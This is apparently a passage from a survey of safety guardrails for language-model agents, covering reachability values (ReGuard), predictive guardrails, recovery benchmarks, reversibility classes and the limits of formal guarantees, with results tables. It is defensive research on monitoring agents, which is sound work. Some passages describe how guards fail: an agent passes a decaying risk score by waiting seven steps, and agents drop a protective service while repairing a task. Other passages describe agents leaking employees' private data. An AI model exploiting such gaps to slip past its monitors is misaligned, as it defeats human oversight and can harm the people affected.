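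### A long-horizon safety value for text

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a guardrail on what happens in the world after an agent acts. The agent never sees the true state s, only text that describes it. The language model encodes the recent observations and actions as an internal state z. The designer specifies a margin ℓ(s), which is negative in a failure state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the budget minus the cart total. The safety value is then

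$$V(z_0) = \max_\pi\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

This is the reachability value with its sign reversed, so a negative value means that no policy can avoid failure. Q(z,a) is the corresponding value if the agent takes action a first. The guardrail, called ReGuard, uses it both to monitor the agent and to correct it:

$$\phi(z,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } Q(z,a) > 0,\\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(z,a') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

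Pandya and colleagues learned Q by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, so that its scores for possible next tokens became safety values. Training for safety alone can turn a model's text into gibberish, so they allowed only tokens to which the original model assigned high probability. They also applied the discount factor, γ = 0.99, once per step in the world rather than once per token. With per-token discounting, if an agent needed 20 tokens for each action, a failure ten actions away would be 200 tokens away, and its weight would drop from 0.90 to 0.13.

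ReGuard does not need access to the agent's weights, so the same guardrail can protect different models. But it learns from a discounted equation like the one Yu and colleagues used, which makes states near the boundary look safer than they are.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two round obstacles on a road 3 m wide. At each step, the agent could steer left, go straight or steer right. Since the car could not stop, it could become unrecoverable well before a collision. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal, and how often it hit an obstacle or left the road, when it controlled the car throughout:

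| Policy | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail given the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step training, labels from that guardrail | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, labels from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard's results were fairly close to those of the guardrail given the exact state. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were not trained for this task and are no longer current, so their results are weak evidence of what newer models could do.

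ReGuard's monitor approved 99% of the actions after which its fallback policy could keep the car safe, but flagged only 56% of those after which the policy failed. It overestimated the policy's ability to recover. Discounting biases this estimate upward, but a guardrail given the exact state was trained the same way and made no such errors, so discounting is probably not the main cause.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter for three open language models. For comparison, they trained a version of LlamaGuard, an output classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. The simulation stopped whenever the classifier refused an action, although a real car would not stop instantly in that case. The classifier gave the lowest failure rate but no more successes than the unprotected models.

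They also paired this classifier with the recovery policy that had reached the goal 81.9% of the time on its own. Success still did not improve much, because the classifier often intervened when recovery was no longer possible. The counts in *Recovery RL* could not distinguish a weak recovery policy from a late handover. Here the recovery policy was good, but the handover was late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

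The shopping test provides weaker evidence. The agent could remove up to five items and succeeded if the total was under $50 at checkout. The paper's "bankruptcy" means only that the cart went over this limit. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model before fine-tuning and seven for GPT-4o, which had no special training. The success rate doesn't depend on which items remained, so it doesn't show whether the guardrail made the purchase less useful.

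In a third test, the guardrail advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model. It intervened in 62.1% of steps, raising the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2% and cutting failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. However, Pandya and colleagues gave the guardrail the correct steering action each time, so the test measures whether it can persuade a driver to act, but not whether it can work out how to escape danger.

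### Asking a language model to predict the consequences

ReGuard needs a simulator that reports safety outcomes, and such simulators rarely exist for office software or the web. Some newer guardrails ask a language model to predict an action's consequences. *SafePred* (2026) does this for immediate and long-term risks. Its failures show that such a guardrail depends on the model's reasoning and the quality of the written safety policy.

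Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this approach on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. In the strictest setting, an agent had to revise any action for which the predictor foresaw a violation. Each pair of figures compares no prediction with this setting:

| Model | Digital safety score | Digital task completion | Confirmed safe success, household |
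|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 26.0% |

The guardrail made all four models safer on digital tasks, though two of them completed noticeably less work. On household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. With the guardrail, the agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens on digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

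Predictions were less reliable for later steps, where a myopic agent needs them most. Zhao and colleagues also found that safety gains could persist even when they deliberately corrupted the predictions, so an agent may benefit from having to reconsider an action even if the prediction is wrong. Conversely, agents still committed violations later in a run after receiving predictions that had been verified in a sandbox.

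### Can agents recover from their own mistakes?

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) put computer-use agents into erroneous states and tested whether they could restore an earlier state. A hidden configuration file may still differ even when the screen matches, so the researchers replayed the rest of a previously successful run from the restored state and checked whether it still completed the task.

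Bang and colleagues found that agents rarely tried to go back unless told to. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open agent they tested, succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Giving agents an explicit recovery procedure with a target state to restore raised success rates by an average of 17.86 percentage points. Agents with extensive training on computer tasks gained less than general-purpose models. Bang and colleagues suspect that training only on forward progress weakens the ability to recover. This is similar to the problem of a robot behind a perfect filter, which never practises recovery.

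Better recovery had little effect on success in whole tasks. With one version of the procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each rate averages only two runs, and the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. EvoCUA's repeated failed attempts to recover often led it further astray.

Restoring an earlier state resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that an agent be able to return to its start, but safety sometimes requires a different kind of repair. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that begin after an agent has caused harm. In one, the agent has posted a file of employees' private data in a public channel. It has to delete the message, check who still has access and send the file to the right people.

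Li and colleagues had a language model propose ten recovery plans and trained a small model on 1,130 human comparisons to choose among them. Using a statistical model of the human ratings, they estimate that people would prefer the resulting recovery 67% of the time over one by Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. This score is relative, so it does not measure how often the agent fully repaired the harm. The tests also assume that the harm has already been detected.

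Training can also start from a bad state. *Self-ReSET* (2026) stores unsafe beginnings of a model's own reasoning and uses reinforcement learning to train the model to continue safely from them. This is like starting the braking car in dangerous but recoverable states, except that a model can abandon a line of reasoning without consequences, while an action may already have changed the world.

### Actions that cannot be undone

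*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context from its effects on the outside world. A developer can always delete the latest part of the context but can reverse only some of the effects. The paper calls an action irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if doing so would cost too much. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together from saved checkpoints so the agent can retry with information from the failed attempt. Restoring a checkpoint cannot reverse a payment or make a leaked file private again. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), finds that tools for undoing such effects are especially rare.

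Whether an action can be undone also depends on whether someone saved the earlier state and on what has changed since, as experiments with files and databases showed in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026). The paper assigns 536 agent tools to five reversibility classes, using rules that take account of how the agent uses each tool. A guard based on these classes stopped the agent for approval in all 29 recorded runs with an attributable successful attack, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguished reading from writing. The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The classes are less certain, since an AI-assisted reviewer agreed with only 75 of the 148 ratings checked.

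Guards whose record of past risks fades can have the same weakness as discounting. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) shows that if a risk score decays geometrically, an agent can pass the guard after a fixed waiting period. If the score starts at 1 and falls by 10% per step, a guard that blocks scores above 0.5 lets the agent through after seven steps, even if the danger remains. The paper's alternative keeps a record that does not decay and limits the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions, however long the agent runs. A limit on an average does not rule out a single disastrous action, though.

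Recovery can remove safeguards. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) finds that when a protective service fails, agents may get a task working again without the protection that service provided.

### Guarantees that do not carry over

Most of the earlier guarantees require a precise definition of failure. A collision is easy to define, but it is hard to say how close an agent is to deceiving a customer or leaking a secret. Without a measure of that closeness, a designer cannot calculate the reachability value, and Yu and colleagues' theorem about the largest feasible set does not apply. People may also disagree about what counts as a good repair. In the study by Li and colleagues, pairs of raters choosing between recovery plans had an agreement score of only 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

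Even with a clear definition, the agent may not know which state it is in. Li and colleagues describe an agent that downloads an update from a vendor's official server, unaware that attackers control the server and have signed the update with a stolen certificate. The agent sees no difference between this update and a legitimate one. *Safety Does Not Compose* proves that no monitor, however capable, can distinguish cases that are identical in everything it observes.

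Pandya and colleagues mostly treat each internal state as corresponding to one state of the world. They note that it may correspond to several, and that an action is then guaranteed to be safe only if it is safe in all of them. The agent would have to reject every update that might be malicious, including those that fix security holes. As on the icy road, there may then be no state from which safety is certain, so Oh and colleagues' theorem about perfect filters does not apply. This problem hardly arises in Pandya and colleagues' driving test, because the text gave the car's position, heading and distances to all obstacles.

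For language-model agents, there is also usually no known limit on how long failure takes. A car that cannot stop hits the wall within seconds, but a thief may use a leaked password tomorrow, next year or never. Massiani and colleagues' penalty and Zhang and colleagues' critic threshold both depend on such a limit, so their guarantees do not carry over to these agents.

Dead-end theory without discounting avoids this limit, but applying it requires knowing how runs end and what other actions would have led to. *SafetyDrift* (2026) estimates the chance of an eventual violation by modelling an agent's accumulated risk as a Markov chain, in which fixed probabilities govern each move between risk levels. If a risky state leads to a violation 2% of the time at each step, ends safely 3% of the time and otherwise stays the same, the chance of an eventual violation is 40%. This estimate reflects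 what agents usually do from that state, so it doesn't show whether a better policy could avoid a violation.

Narrower guarantees are still possible. If an agent works in a sealed copy of a computer, restoring a saved snapshot can serve as the shield's backup controller, but only for changes inside that copy. A fixed rule can also block a specified action every time, if the software can check the rule before the action runs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) claims a guarantee only for the blocked action, because the agent may still fail to recover afterwards.
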